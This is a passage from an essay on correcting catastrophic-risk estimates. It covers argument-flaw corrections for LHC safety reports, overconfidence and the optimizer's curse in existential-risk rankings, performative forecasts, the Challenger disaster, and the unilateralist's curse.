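Ord and colleagues then asked what values of P(not A) and P(X|not A) would make the LHC acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so a probability P(X) of doing so means 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) expected deaths, even if one leaves out future generations. Let L be the largest number of expected deaths that society would accept for the experiment. Since P(X) can't be smaller than the error term,

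P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × L.

If L is 1,000, the product must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought it unwise to assume such a low value without an argument for it, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

Kent had applied the same measure to RHIC. The strangelet limit came to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorized the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Whether expected deaths are the right measure when probabilities are so tiny is a question for decision theory, but the inequality does show how much depends on two numbers that safety reports leave out. Here is what happens to an estimate of one in a billion under different guesses:

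| P(not A) | P(X given not A) | P(X) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 in 10 million | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 13 |

The results differ by a factor of 500,000, mostly because of P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what its value is, and this is the weakest part of the method. But a reader can narrow it down by asking what kind of flaw the argument might have.

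Many flaws would only raise the upper limit on a risk. If an astronomer underestimated the supernova rate by a factor of three, the limit would rise from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁹. Suppose that 99 in 100 flaws would raise an estimate of one in a billion to at most one in a million, and that the rest would leave the reader with the probability she would have assigned without the argument, say 1 in 10,000. Then P(X|not A) is at most about two in a million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, her P(X) is about three in a billion, which is close to the report's own figure. Someone who thinks that a typical flaw would invalidate the argument, or who would be much more worried without it, will get a far higher probability.

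The history of the collider debate somewhat supports a low value for the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Critics found gaps in the argument from the Moon, the argument from supernovae and the correction for the selection effect, but none of these gaps was a reason to expect a disaster. Castle Bravo was different because its designers already knew they were setting off a hydrogen bomb and were unsure only of the size of the explosion, so overlooking a source of energy led directly to a larger one. A flaw in a collider argument is less likely to be disastrous because a disaster would also require a very particular kind of new physics.

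So the formula shows that nobody should have a credence of one in a billion based on a single long argument, unless they have other reasons to think the danger remote, but it can't show that the right credence is one in a million. This applies even more strongly to 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure Mangano gave in a talk. Johnson introduces it as the odds of a black-hole disaster, but explains in a footnote that it was the probability that a certain white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. The figure is a step inside the argument, and is far smaller than any sensible estimate of the chance that the argument is wrong.

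### Objections to the method

A mistake in a risk report could mean that the true risk is lower or higher than the estimate. Correcting for a possible mistake raises the estimate only when P(X|not A) is greater than P(X|A). If the reported risk is one in a billion, nearly any plausible value of P(X|not A) is greater. The correction lowers an estimate that is close to 1.

A small chance of error makes little difference to an estimate that isn't extreme. If a report's estimate is 10% and its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, P(X) lies between 9.99% and 10.09% whatever P(X|not A) is. If the chance of a flaw is 40%, however, P(X) could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, and the formula doesn't determine whether to raise or lower the estimate. Much of the work behind estimates of a few percent for new technologies is closer to this second case, since it has no established theory to rely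 on. The reader then has to decide what she would believe without the argument, or correct for overconfidence in general, for instance by shrinking the estimate on the log-odds scale.

Others object that the method would forbid everything, because no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so disaster seems just as likely to follow from not dropping one, and the two risks cancel. One physicist similarly joked to the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the LHC would make dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man, because quantum mechanics gives almost any event some tiny probability, whereas the LHC's critics had pointed to a specific process that published theories allowed. The distinction seems right, but someone still has to judge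 when a mechanism is plausible enough to count. Even where there is a mechanism, the method remains open to Pascal-style objections about whether tiny probabilities of enormous losses should guide action at all.

The method also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. In their example the estimate becomes

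0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the report's figure. Their paper does contain a slip, as it happens. In answering the objection that errors could lower the risk, they write P(X|A) where they must mean P(X|not A). It is the harmless kind of error, because the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.

### What the colliders have shown since

*The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) reviews a quarter of a century of discovery at the Brookhaven collider. The Earth's survival over that time is weak evidence about the arguments of 1999. Even if we ignore the selection effect, it favours zero risk over a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.03. Some disasters would also be slow. Johnson cites an estimate by Giddings and Mangano that a stable black hole in a world with one extra dimension might need 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

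Collider measurements are more useful because they test particular steps in the argument. Ellis and colleagues report that the mix of particles at RHIC fits a simple model based on temperature and the density of matter. According to that model, if strangelets exist at all, the LHC should make them even less often than RHIC.

Experiments at the LHC have also searched for black holes. In *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, the CMS Collaboration (2026) used collisions at 13 trillion electronvolts (TeV) and excluded one type of black hole with masses below 8.4 to 11.4 TeV in models with large extra dimensions. In *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) found no sign of another type in data from 2022 to 2024 at 13.6 TeV, and set mass limits as high as 9.4 TeV. Every version of the black-hole disaster requires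 that the LHC can produce black holes, and these results make that less likely.

The LHC searches do not test the later parts of the safety argument. ATLAS looked for an electron or a muon together with many other particles, which a black hole would produce if it decayed immediately. A stable, neutral black hole would not produce them. And because the LHC has detected no black holes, physicists have not been able to use it to confirm that they evaporate.

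The results also don't show that a more powerful machine would be safe. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the safety analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider, with about seven times the energy of the LHC. They had to work out again how many black holes it could make, how many the Earth would trap, and what the survival of dense stars implies. They concluded that it could not produce stable black holes with an electric charge.

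## Correcting for overconfidence in the right direction

An estimate of a few percent may need correcting in either direction, unlike a collider report's estimate of one in a billion. If an analyst gives some catastrophe a 10% chance this century and turns out to be overconfident, we need to know what probability she should have started from before we can tell whether to raise or lower her estimate.

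### Moving an estimate back towards its starting point

A forecaster starts from the probability that general background knowledge supports, and moves away from it because of what she thinks she knows about the particular case. If she is overconfident, she moves too far, and the correction takes her part of the way back:

corrected log-odds = k × stated log-odds + (1 − k) × reference log-odds.

The reference is the starting probability, and k is the share of the forecaster's move away from it that her knowledge justifies. If k is 1, the reader keeps her estimate, and if k is 0, the reader keeps the reference. An overconfident forecaster has a k below 1. An underconfident one has a k above 1, so the correction moves her estimate further from the reference.

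The formula comes from *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn 2012), which also derives k. If a forecaster's log-odds, measured from the reference, are normally distributed with mean +m for events that happen and −m for events that don't, and with variance v in both cases, Bayes' rule gives k = 2m/v. When m is 1 and v is 2, k is 1. If v is 4 instead, k falls to 0.5, because the variance is twice what it would be for a calibrated forecaster with the same m.

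At k = 0.5, the corrected odds are the square root of the product of the stated odds and the reference odds. A stated probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a reference of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The product is 1/8,991 and its square root is about 1/95, so the corrected probability is about 1%. If the reference is instead 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the corrected odds are the square root of 1/9, which is 1/3, and the corrected probability is 25%. With the same degree of overconfidence, the forecaster has overestimated the risk about tenfold in the first case and underestimated it by more than half in the second.

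| Stated probability | Corrected, reference 0.1% | Corrected, reference 1% | Corrected, reference 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 32 in a million |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 23% | 75% |

In every column, the correction raises the one-in-a-billion estimate, which is far below all of these references, and lowers the 90% estimate. Whether the corrected 90% estimate is a large risk or a moderate one depends on the reference.

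The reference also matters when a reader applies a track record to a new kind of question. Suppose the expert whose 1% events happen 4% of the time built her record on political questions with a reference of 50%, which implies a k of about 0.69. She now gives 1% to a catastrophe with a reference of 0.1%. If the same k applies, her estimate should fall to about 0.5%. Replacing her 1% with 4% would treat catastrophes as if they were as common as the events in her record.

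### Bias needs a different correction

Some forecasters exaggerate every danger, and others play every danger down. Kahn deals with this separately, by subtracting a bias term b from the stated log-odds before applying k:

corrected log-odds = k × (stated log-odds − b) + (1 − k) × reference log-odds.

For a forecaster who is biased but not overconfident, k is 1 and the correction is a plain shift. If an alarmist multiplies the odds of every danger by ten, the reader divides them by ten, and his 10% becomes 1.1%. The overconfident analyst's 10% became almost the same figure with a reference of 0.1%, so the reader can't tell from a single estimate which fault a forecaster has. But the two corrections give different results for smaller risks. If both forecasters give another danger a probability of 0.001%, the alarmist's figure should fall to 0.0001%, while the overconfident analyst's should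 rise to 0.01%.

A forecaster can be both biased and overconfident, and correcting the two faults can move his estimate in opposite directions. Suppose he triples the odds of every danger and has a k of 0.5, on a question where the reference is 50%. Removing the bias lowers his estimate from 10% to 3.6%, and correcting the overconfidence then raises it to 16%. So proof that a forecaster is an alarmist doesn't settle whether his estimate is too high. The reader also needs his forecasts, some above the reference and some below, for a range of dangers whose outcomes are known.

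### Choosing the reference

People who want to avoid overconfidence often move their estimates towards 50% without noticing that they have chosen a reference point. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, calls this "humility bias". In titotal's example, someone asks a friend named Ed for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is roughly 700 times too high.

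The same mistake can make a low estimate look reckless. titotal quotes a forum post about the risk of someone using asteroid-deflection technology to steer an asteroid into the Earth. The post suggests that putting the chance of this below 1 in 10,000 this century would be overconfident. titotal replies that very few people want to kill billions, that the plot would need dozens or hundreds of them to cooperate, and that making an asteroid hit a planet is harder than making it miss. These are reasons to start from a very low probability, and keeping the estimate there doesn't require special confidence.

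For a new technology, the reference is much more open to dispute. A reader who compares AI with earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, will choose a low reference, while one who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will choose a much higher one. The forecaster's overconfidence doesn't imply either choice, so two readers can agree about her k and still correct her in opposite directions. It would help if they argued about the reference openly.

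A reader should also ask whether the forecaster has already corrected for overconfidence. Someone whose first estimate was 20% may have said 5% out of modesty, and lowering the 5% again would count the same doubt twice.

### Should confidence match reliability?

The formula depends on the assumption that facts about a forecaster should change what we believe about the event. Philosophers call such facts higher-order evidence and have found it surprisingly hard to explain why they matter. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, Ye (2023) imagines a detective who concludes from fingerprints and witnesses that Jack is the murderer. The detective then learns that someone has slipped him a drug that makes his conclusions about murders no better than coin tosses. The drug has nothing to do with whether Jack did it, and the fingerprints still point to Jack, yet it seems wrong for the detective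 to remain convinced.

Calibrationists hold that a person's credence in a conclusion should equal their expected reliability, meaning how likely they should think they are to get such a question right. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether we should treat our own opinions like the readings of an instrument, which we trust only as far as we think it accurate. He states, without quite endorsing, the rule that if I conclude something is true, my credence in it should equal the reliability I expected of myself on that question beforehand.

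Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, test White's rule on the case of Anton, an anaesthesiologist who has to choose between two doses. He correctly concludes that dose B is right, then learns that his breakfast contained mushrooms that leave doctors right only 60% of the time on this kind of problem. Under the rule, Anton should now be 60% confident in B, which seems sensible. But his colleague Anna has eaten the same breakfast, misread the same evidence and chosen A. Under the rule, she should be 60% confident in A, and she would be no less rational than Anton. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that both doctors should be 60% confident in the dose that the evidence actually favours, which is B.

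They also explain what would go wrong if Anton accepted that he was impaired but stayed sure of his answers. After treating many patients, he could tell himself that he had got every dose right and conclude, without checking any of them, that the mushrooms must not have affected him. Someone who forecasts human extinction could reason the same way, since no outcome will ever contradict her and she can easily mistake her conviction for a good record.

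Schoenfield (2015) argues in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* that both versions fail. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then hears that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only 60% of the time because the air is thin. Suppose her calculation was wrong. Under White's rule, she should be 60% confident that she will make it. Schoenfield objects that this makes rationality too easy to achieve, because in a wide range of cases anyone whose confidence matched their expected reliability would count as rational, however badly they had assessed the evidence. Under Sliwa and Horowitz's version, she should be 60% confident that she will *not* make it. It is hard to see how she could follow that advice, since she has just calculated that she will make it and has no idea where she went wrong.

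The dilemma is less serious for someone reading another person's risk estimate. Readers who can assess the argument behind the estimate should do so, and give less weight to the forecaster's reliability. Otherwise they have only the forecaster's verdict and record to go on, much as they would with a thermometer.

A different objection applies to readers as much as to forecasters. In *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, Isaacs (2021) argues that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. Suppose an analyst classifies new technologies as safe or catastrophic and gets 90% of each kind right. If 100 of 100,000 technologies are catastrophic, she flags 90 of them, but also 9,990 of the 99,900 safe ones. The probability that a technology she flags is catastrophic is therefore 90 in 10,080, or about 0.9%. Someone who matched his credence to her 90%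 reliability would overestimate the danger about a hundredfold.

A calibrationist can reply that the relevant reliability is how often she is right *when she says "catastrophic"*, which is 0.9%. Sliwa and Horowitz describe White's reasoning in these terms, as being about how reliable a process is given the result it has produced. The reply seems good, but it concedes the practical point that an overall success rate is no guide to a warning about something rare. The difference doesn't show in Anton's case because nothing in the story makes one dose more likely than the other at the start.

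The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has a rule that avoids several of these problems. She derives it from the Principal Principle, which says that credence should match known chance, as *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If events that a forecaster calls 10% likely have an objective probability of 2%, one's credence should be 2%, and if their objective probability is 20%, it should be 20%. The correction can therefore raise confidence as well as lower it. Anna can apply the rule if she knows only what she concluded and how such conclusions tend to turn out. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence about reliability. If a reader thinks the objective probability of events the forecaster calls 10% likely is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the reader's credence should be 6%.

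Nobody has a calibration curve for extinction forecasts, so a reader has to use one from other questions, and the curve depends on which questions are chosen. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) asks when a finding such as "only 60% of the opinions people hold with 80% confidence are true" justifies calling people irrationally overconfident. If an experimenter fills a test with trick questions, even sensible people will be wrong more often than they expect.

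### Why the top threat on a list is probably overestimated

Readers usually hear about the dangers at the top of somebody's list, so the estimates they see are too high on average, even if the person who made the list had no bias. Suppose threat A has a probability of 0.25% and threat B has 1%. An evaluator overestimates A eightfold, at 2%, and gets B nearly right, at 1.1%. A ranks first because of the error. If the evaluator had underestimated A, it would have ranked below B and readers would not have heard about it.

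This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. Companies allow for a version of it at auctions by bidding less than they think the prize is worth, since the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated its value most. The charity evaluator GiveWell cut its estimate of the benefits of deworming by a factor of about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) gives this example and reports finding no similar adjustment in estimates of existential risk.

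titotal simulated an evaluator who ranks 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law that starts at one in ten million, so that threats above any given level become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in probability. The evaluator's error multiplies or divides each true probability by a random factor, which stays within a hundredfold in either direction about 68% of the time. titotal chose the power law because earthquakes, war deaths and many other measures of danger roughly follow one, and took the size of the errors from the spread of experts' answers in surveys. Any estimate above 100% counts as 100%.

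Over several thousand runs, the evaluator overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of 60,000. The evaluator typically reported a danger of about 1% when the truth was about one in a million. With 10 threats instead of 100, the factor fell to around 1,000, and each tenfold change in the typical error changed the overestimate by a factor of about 100. Even an evaluator who underestimated every threat a thousandfold on average still overestimated the top one about tenfold. titotal could make the effect disappear only by combining several favourable assumptions, such as few threats, small errors and a strong bias towards optimism.

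The correction for this is the same formula as before. Let s be the standard deviation of the errors and t that of the true risks, both in powers of ten. If both follow bell curves, and the probabilities are small, the right weight for an estimate is

k = t² / (t² + s²),

with the typical threat as the reference. The highest of 100 estimates will then be too high by about 2.5 × s² / √(t² + s²) powers of ten. titotal's power law gives t a value of only 0.43, against 2 for s.

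| Spread of errors (s) | Spread of true risks (t) | k | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 77,000 times |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3,400 times |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 13 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.94 | 2 times |

The first row comes close to titotal's result, which arises because, with these settings, an expert's estimate should get only about 4% of the weight and the typical threat the rest. A commenter, dan.pandori, similarly objected that the true risks in the simulation span about two orders of magnitude while the errors span about eight. titotal answered with a run in which the true risks varied more and the errors less, and the median overestimate was still a factor of over 100. In the table, though, the factor falls quickly as the errors shrink.

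The dispute depends largely on how big the errors are, and survey answers measure that poorly. When one survey asked AI experts about the chance of extinction within five years, their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. This spread may overstate the errors, since some people may have just picked a number to mean "practically zero", and a group's median is less erratic than its members' answers. But an error that everybody shares doesn't add to the spread, so the true errors could also be larger than the surveys suggest.

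The result also depends heavily on the assumed distribution of true risks. Under titotal's settings, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is about one in a thousand, before the evaluator has looked at any of them. Another commenter, Jack_S, complained that the simulation excludes genuinely likely threats by assumption and gives the evaluator no way to learn from evidence. A third, Jim Buhler, pointed out that health charities can be compared with many predecessors, and doubted that very different causes have any such reference class. titotal concedes that the power law is the weakest part of the argument and that the factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. I would take the direction of the effect seriously but ignore the 50,000 figure.

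The curse also pushes the dangers people know least about up the ranking. In another simulation, titotal gave 50 "grounded" threats errors of about tenfold and 50 "speculative" ones errors of about a hundredfold, with the true risks drawn from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Toby Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal doesn't conclude that Ord ranked the two risks in the wrong order, because that depends on how much more uncertain the AI estimate is. As the commenter MaxReith noted, when all the errors are of similar size, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best guess for the most dangerous one, though its estimate needs to be lowered.

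The curse can affect even someone who has studied only one danger. If she had chosen that danger at random, it would not. But people ask her about AI rather than supervolcanoes because others have already ranked AI near the top, and she may share the beliefs that put it there. Jack_S replies that many researchers came to worry about AI independently, because of the arguments, and often before anyone had ranked or quantified anything. To the extent that this is true, their agreement is real evidence and the correction should be smaller.

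### Who makes the estimates

Selection also affects who makes the forecasts. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it and recruit others, while those who come to think it negligible may leave the field. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, and people's estimates scatter evenly around it, typically by a factor of ten in odds. If everybody above 1% joins the field and nobody else does, the median in the field will be nearly 5%, even though errors across the whole population balance out.

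Once inside, people hear each other's estimates. titotal describes how a well-known thinker might say 5% about a new threat, after which others start from 5% when asked, and that figure becomes the moderate position. If the first person had said 0.1%, that might have become the norm instead. Psychologists have found that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations after a roulette wheel landed on a high number.

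Specialists are a selected group, but that alone doesn't justify discounting their estimates. Some joined the field because they had looked at the evidence, so their higher estimates partly reflect knowledge that outsiders lack. Knowing what they believed before they started, and what changed their minds, would help separate the effect of this knowledge from that of selection. Selection can also lower estimates, because people who build a technology are more likely than average to think it safe. They often write the safety reports, as CERN's physicists did for the LHC.

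### Pressures towards low estimates

Several common habits of thought make people underestimate catastrophes. titotal lists normalcy bias, the expectation that the future will resemble the present, which leads people to ignore warnings of natural disasters, and the ostrich effect, in which they avoid information that might distress them. Both also affect specialists, who can find it hard to take seriously something that has never happened.

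Breaking a disaster into steps can produce a probability that is far too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Silver later accepted that this was much too low. The likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate strong enough to survive one is more likely to survive the next. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each later one given success so far, the answer would have been about 16%. An estimate of extinction risk that multiplies the probabilities of six doubtful steps can go wrong in the same way, for instance if the failure of one safeguard makes the next more likely to fail.

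The optimizer's curse also works in reverse. Just as threats at the top of a list are there partly because someone overestimated them, those at the bottom are there partly because someone underestimated them, and titotal accepts that some threats are probably far more likely than anyone thinks. Researchers only recently became alarmed about mirror bacteria, for example, which are synthetic organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. A danger that everyone dismisses at first glance never gets onto a list, so readers have no estimate of it to correct.

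## When beliefs about a risk change the risk

If a danger is left off a list of risks, nobody prepares for it. A mistaken belief can change a risk only by changing what people do, so its effect depends on what they are able to do.

People can do nothing about an asteroid they have not detected, so their beliefs about how common impacts are do not affect whether it will hit the Earth. Once astronomers have found it, beliefs begin to matter, because a government that expects an impact may send a spacecraft to push the asteroid aside. With the asteroid 2024 YR4, better measurements removed the concern about an impact before any government had to decide whether to do this. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics depend on human choices from the start, so beliefs about these risks can always affect their probability.

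In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern distinguished forecasts of natural events from forecasts of social ones, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023). Their survey, *Performative Prediction*, covers forecasts that influence what they predict. Some of these forecasts are self-defeating. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Others are self-fulfilling, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and gets her to watch it by displaying it prominently.

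### A forecast that can't come true

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening this century without precautions and a 1% chance with them. The government will take precautions only if it believes the risk is above 5%, and it believes whatever its chief forecaster publishes. She cannot publish a correct forecast, because any forecast of 5% or less leaves the chance at 10% and any higher forecast lowers it to 1%. If she corrects each forecast by publishing the chance it produced, she will keep alternating between 10% and 1%.

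The sudden jump at 5% causes the trouble. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this by plotting the resulting chance against the published one inside a square, with a diagonal marking where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal. The government's threshold breaks the line at 5%, where it jumps from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it.

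Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know the threshold and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 10%. If she publishes a forecast b in that range, the probability that the government acts is b/10%, so the expected chance of catastrophe is

10% − 0.9 × b.

This equals b when b is about 5.3%. She can publish that figure and still believe it afterwards.

However, publishing 10% would have done more good than publishing the forecast that comes true, because the government would certainly have acted and the chance would have been 1%. If she forecast 5.3% for many such hazards, she would be perfectly calibrated, but there would be over five times as many catastrophes as if the government took precautions every time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of a related failure, in which forecasts that influence events are perfectly calibrated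 but explain none of the variation between those events.

Scoring her forecasts would not keep her honest either, because proper scoring rules are only guaranteed to reward honesty when the forecast doesn't affect the event. Here her expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.050 if she says 5.3% and 0.018 if she says 10%. The false forecast scores better because it makes the catastrophe less likely and so easier to predict. According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the probability that results from it. In this example the incentive to exaggerate makes people safer, but a forecaster who could turn a 50% danger into a near certainty would also improve her score by doing so.

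### Forecasts that take the action as given

The forecaster can avoid all this by publishing two numbers that are correct whatever anyone believes, 10% without precautions and 1% with them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. In their example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. No single forecast can be right, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution. LEAP's separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress are also conditional, but on the pace of the technology rather than on a precaution.

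With separate estimates of the risk with and without precautions, the government can also work out how much its precautions would achieve, which it can't do from a single overall estimate. If everyone is confident that a spacecraft will deflect an asteroid, the overall probability of impact is close to zero, but cancelling the spacecraft for that reason would raise it again.

Conditional forecasts can still go wrong if the forecast affects events in some other way. A public warning that a rival country is likely to attack might frighten that country into attacking first, whatever defences the government chooses. The forecaster would then also have to allow for the rival's reaction to the warning.

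She must also distinguish the effect of taking precautions from how often catastrophe happens when precautions are taken. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that people with plenty of vitamin D die less often partly because they are also richer and thinner, so their death rate does not show what taking vitamin D would do. The same confusion can make good precautions look harmful. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be serious or imaginary. If it is serious, precautions cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 2%, and if it is imaginary, the chance is zero either way. On average, precautions cut the chance from 10% to 1%, as before. Now suppose the government has secret intelligence and takes precautions only when the danger is serious. Catastrophe then follows precautions 2% of the time and never follows inaction. An outsider could forecast both frequencies correctly and wrongly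 conclude that precautions cause catastrophes.

Another difficulty is that nobody can check the forecast for an action the government did not take. Boeken and colleagues show how a forecaster might exploit this. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance, and an official picks whichever plan the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the official picks A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she claims that A has only a 20% chance but is honest about B, he picks B, and her expected score improves to 0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. Since A is never tried, he never finds out that she lied about it.

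One solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the official. She then has no reason to steer him towards the worse plan, but she also isn't penalized for wrong numbers that lead to the right choice. Another method gives every plan some chance of being chosen, so that any forecast might be tested. That may be acceptable for advertising campaigns, but no government should randomly skip a precaution against extinction to grade its forecasters.

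### When a warning is followed by nothing

If people heed a warning, the absence of a disaster can be weak evidence against the warning, though critics often conclude from it that the warning was wrong. Suppose a forecaster put the risk at 90% without precautions and 1% with them, while a sceptic put it at 0.1% either way. If the government did nothing and no catastrophe occurred, the outcome would favour the sceptic by a factor of about 10. If the government took the precautions, the same outcome would favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.01, because both expected it.

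For the same reason, the forecaster can't cite the quiet century as proof that the precautions worked. To tell who was right, we would have to look at how the danger was supposed to arise. Inspectors might have intercepted something that would otherwise have caused a disaster, or a country that took no precautions might have suffered one. A risk to all of humanity leaves no unaffected country for comparison, so evidence such as interceptions matters more.

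### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

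The record of earlier rockets did not support the managers. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, and rockets of this kind had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

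The shuttle's own flights were no better evidence for the low figure. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it favoured 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' 1 in 100 by a factor of only about 1.3. With the loss included, the 25 flights favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1.

Some of those safe flights had also given warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the designers had not intended them to erode. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut through a full radius, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge's design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, and without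 understanding why the beam cracked, nobody can be sure that the crack will stop there next time.

The low estimate affected decisions to fly. Someone who thought the risk was 1 in 100 would have seen the damaged seals as a reason to stop flying and redesign them. Officials who thought a failure was almost impossible took each safe return as further evidence that they could accept the damage. The danger therefore remained, just as it did when the imaginary government believed the risk was 2%.

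However, Feynman's account doesn't show that the estimate alone caused the launch. He blamed the launch schedule, which led NASA to gradually relax its safety criteria to certify flights in time. He also suspected that managers might have quoted such a tiny risk to secure funding. If so, their wish to keep flying produced the estimate at least as much as the estimate encouraged them to fly. The dead included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, and Feynman thought the estimate's most serious consequence was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to board the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner.

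He was much more impressed by the shuttle's software. A separate group tested each program as if it were a customer hoping to find faults, and the engineers treated any error it found as very serious. The group had found errors only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the expensive tests, which they considered unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman objected that even small changes to one part of a program could cause errors in another. A good record under careful testing is not evidence that the programs would be safe without it.

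### Fears that create dangers

Overestimating a danger can make people safer, but it can also make them create a new one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a simple model of a forecast that pulls the chance towards itself:

new chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original chance,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures the forecast's influence. Suppose the chance of a war is 10%, a respected analyst puts it at 40%, and α is 0.5 because both sides start to arm. The chance rises to 25%. The analyst has made war more likely and has also hidden half of the original error, since the forecast is now only 15 percentage points too high instead of 30.

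In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His fear of a German bomb did not bring one about, but it helped start work on an Allied one.

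### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat assumed, correctly, that other scientists were making the same discovery. Any one of them could have released the information, even if all the others preferred silence. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each of several people can take a step alone, the person who judges it most favourably decides for everyone.

Suppose ten laboratories can each release a hazardous organism that would in fact do great harm. Each wants only the common good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. The probability that at least one does so is

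1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 65%.

No laboratory is selfish or biased, and each would get the answer right nine times in ten. To bring the group's risk down to 10%, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%.

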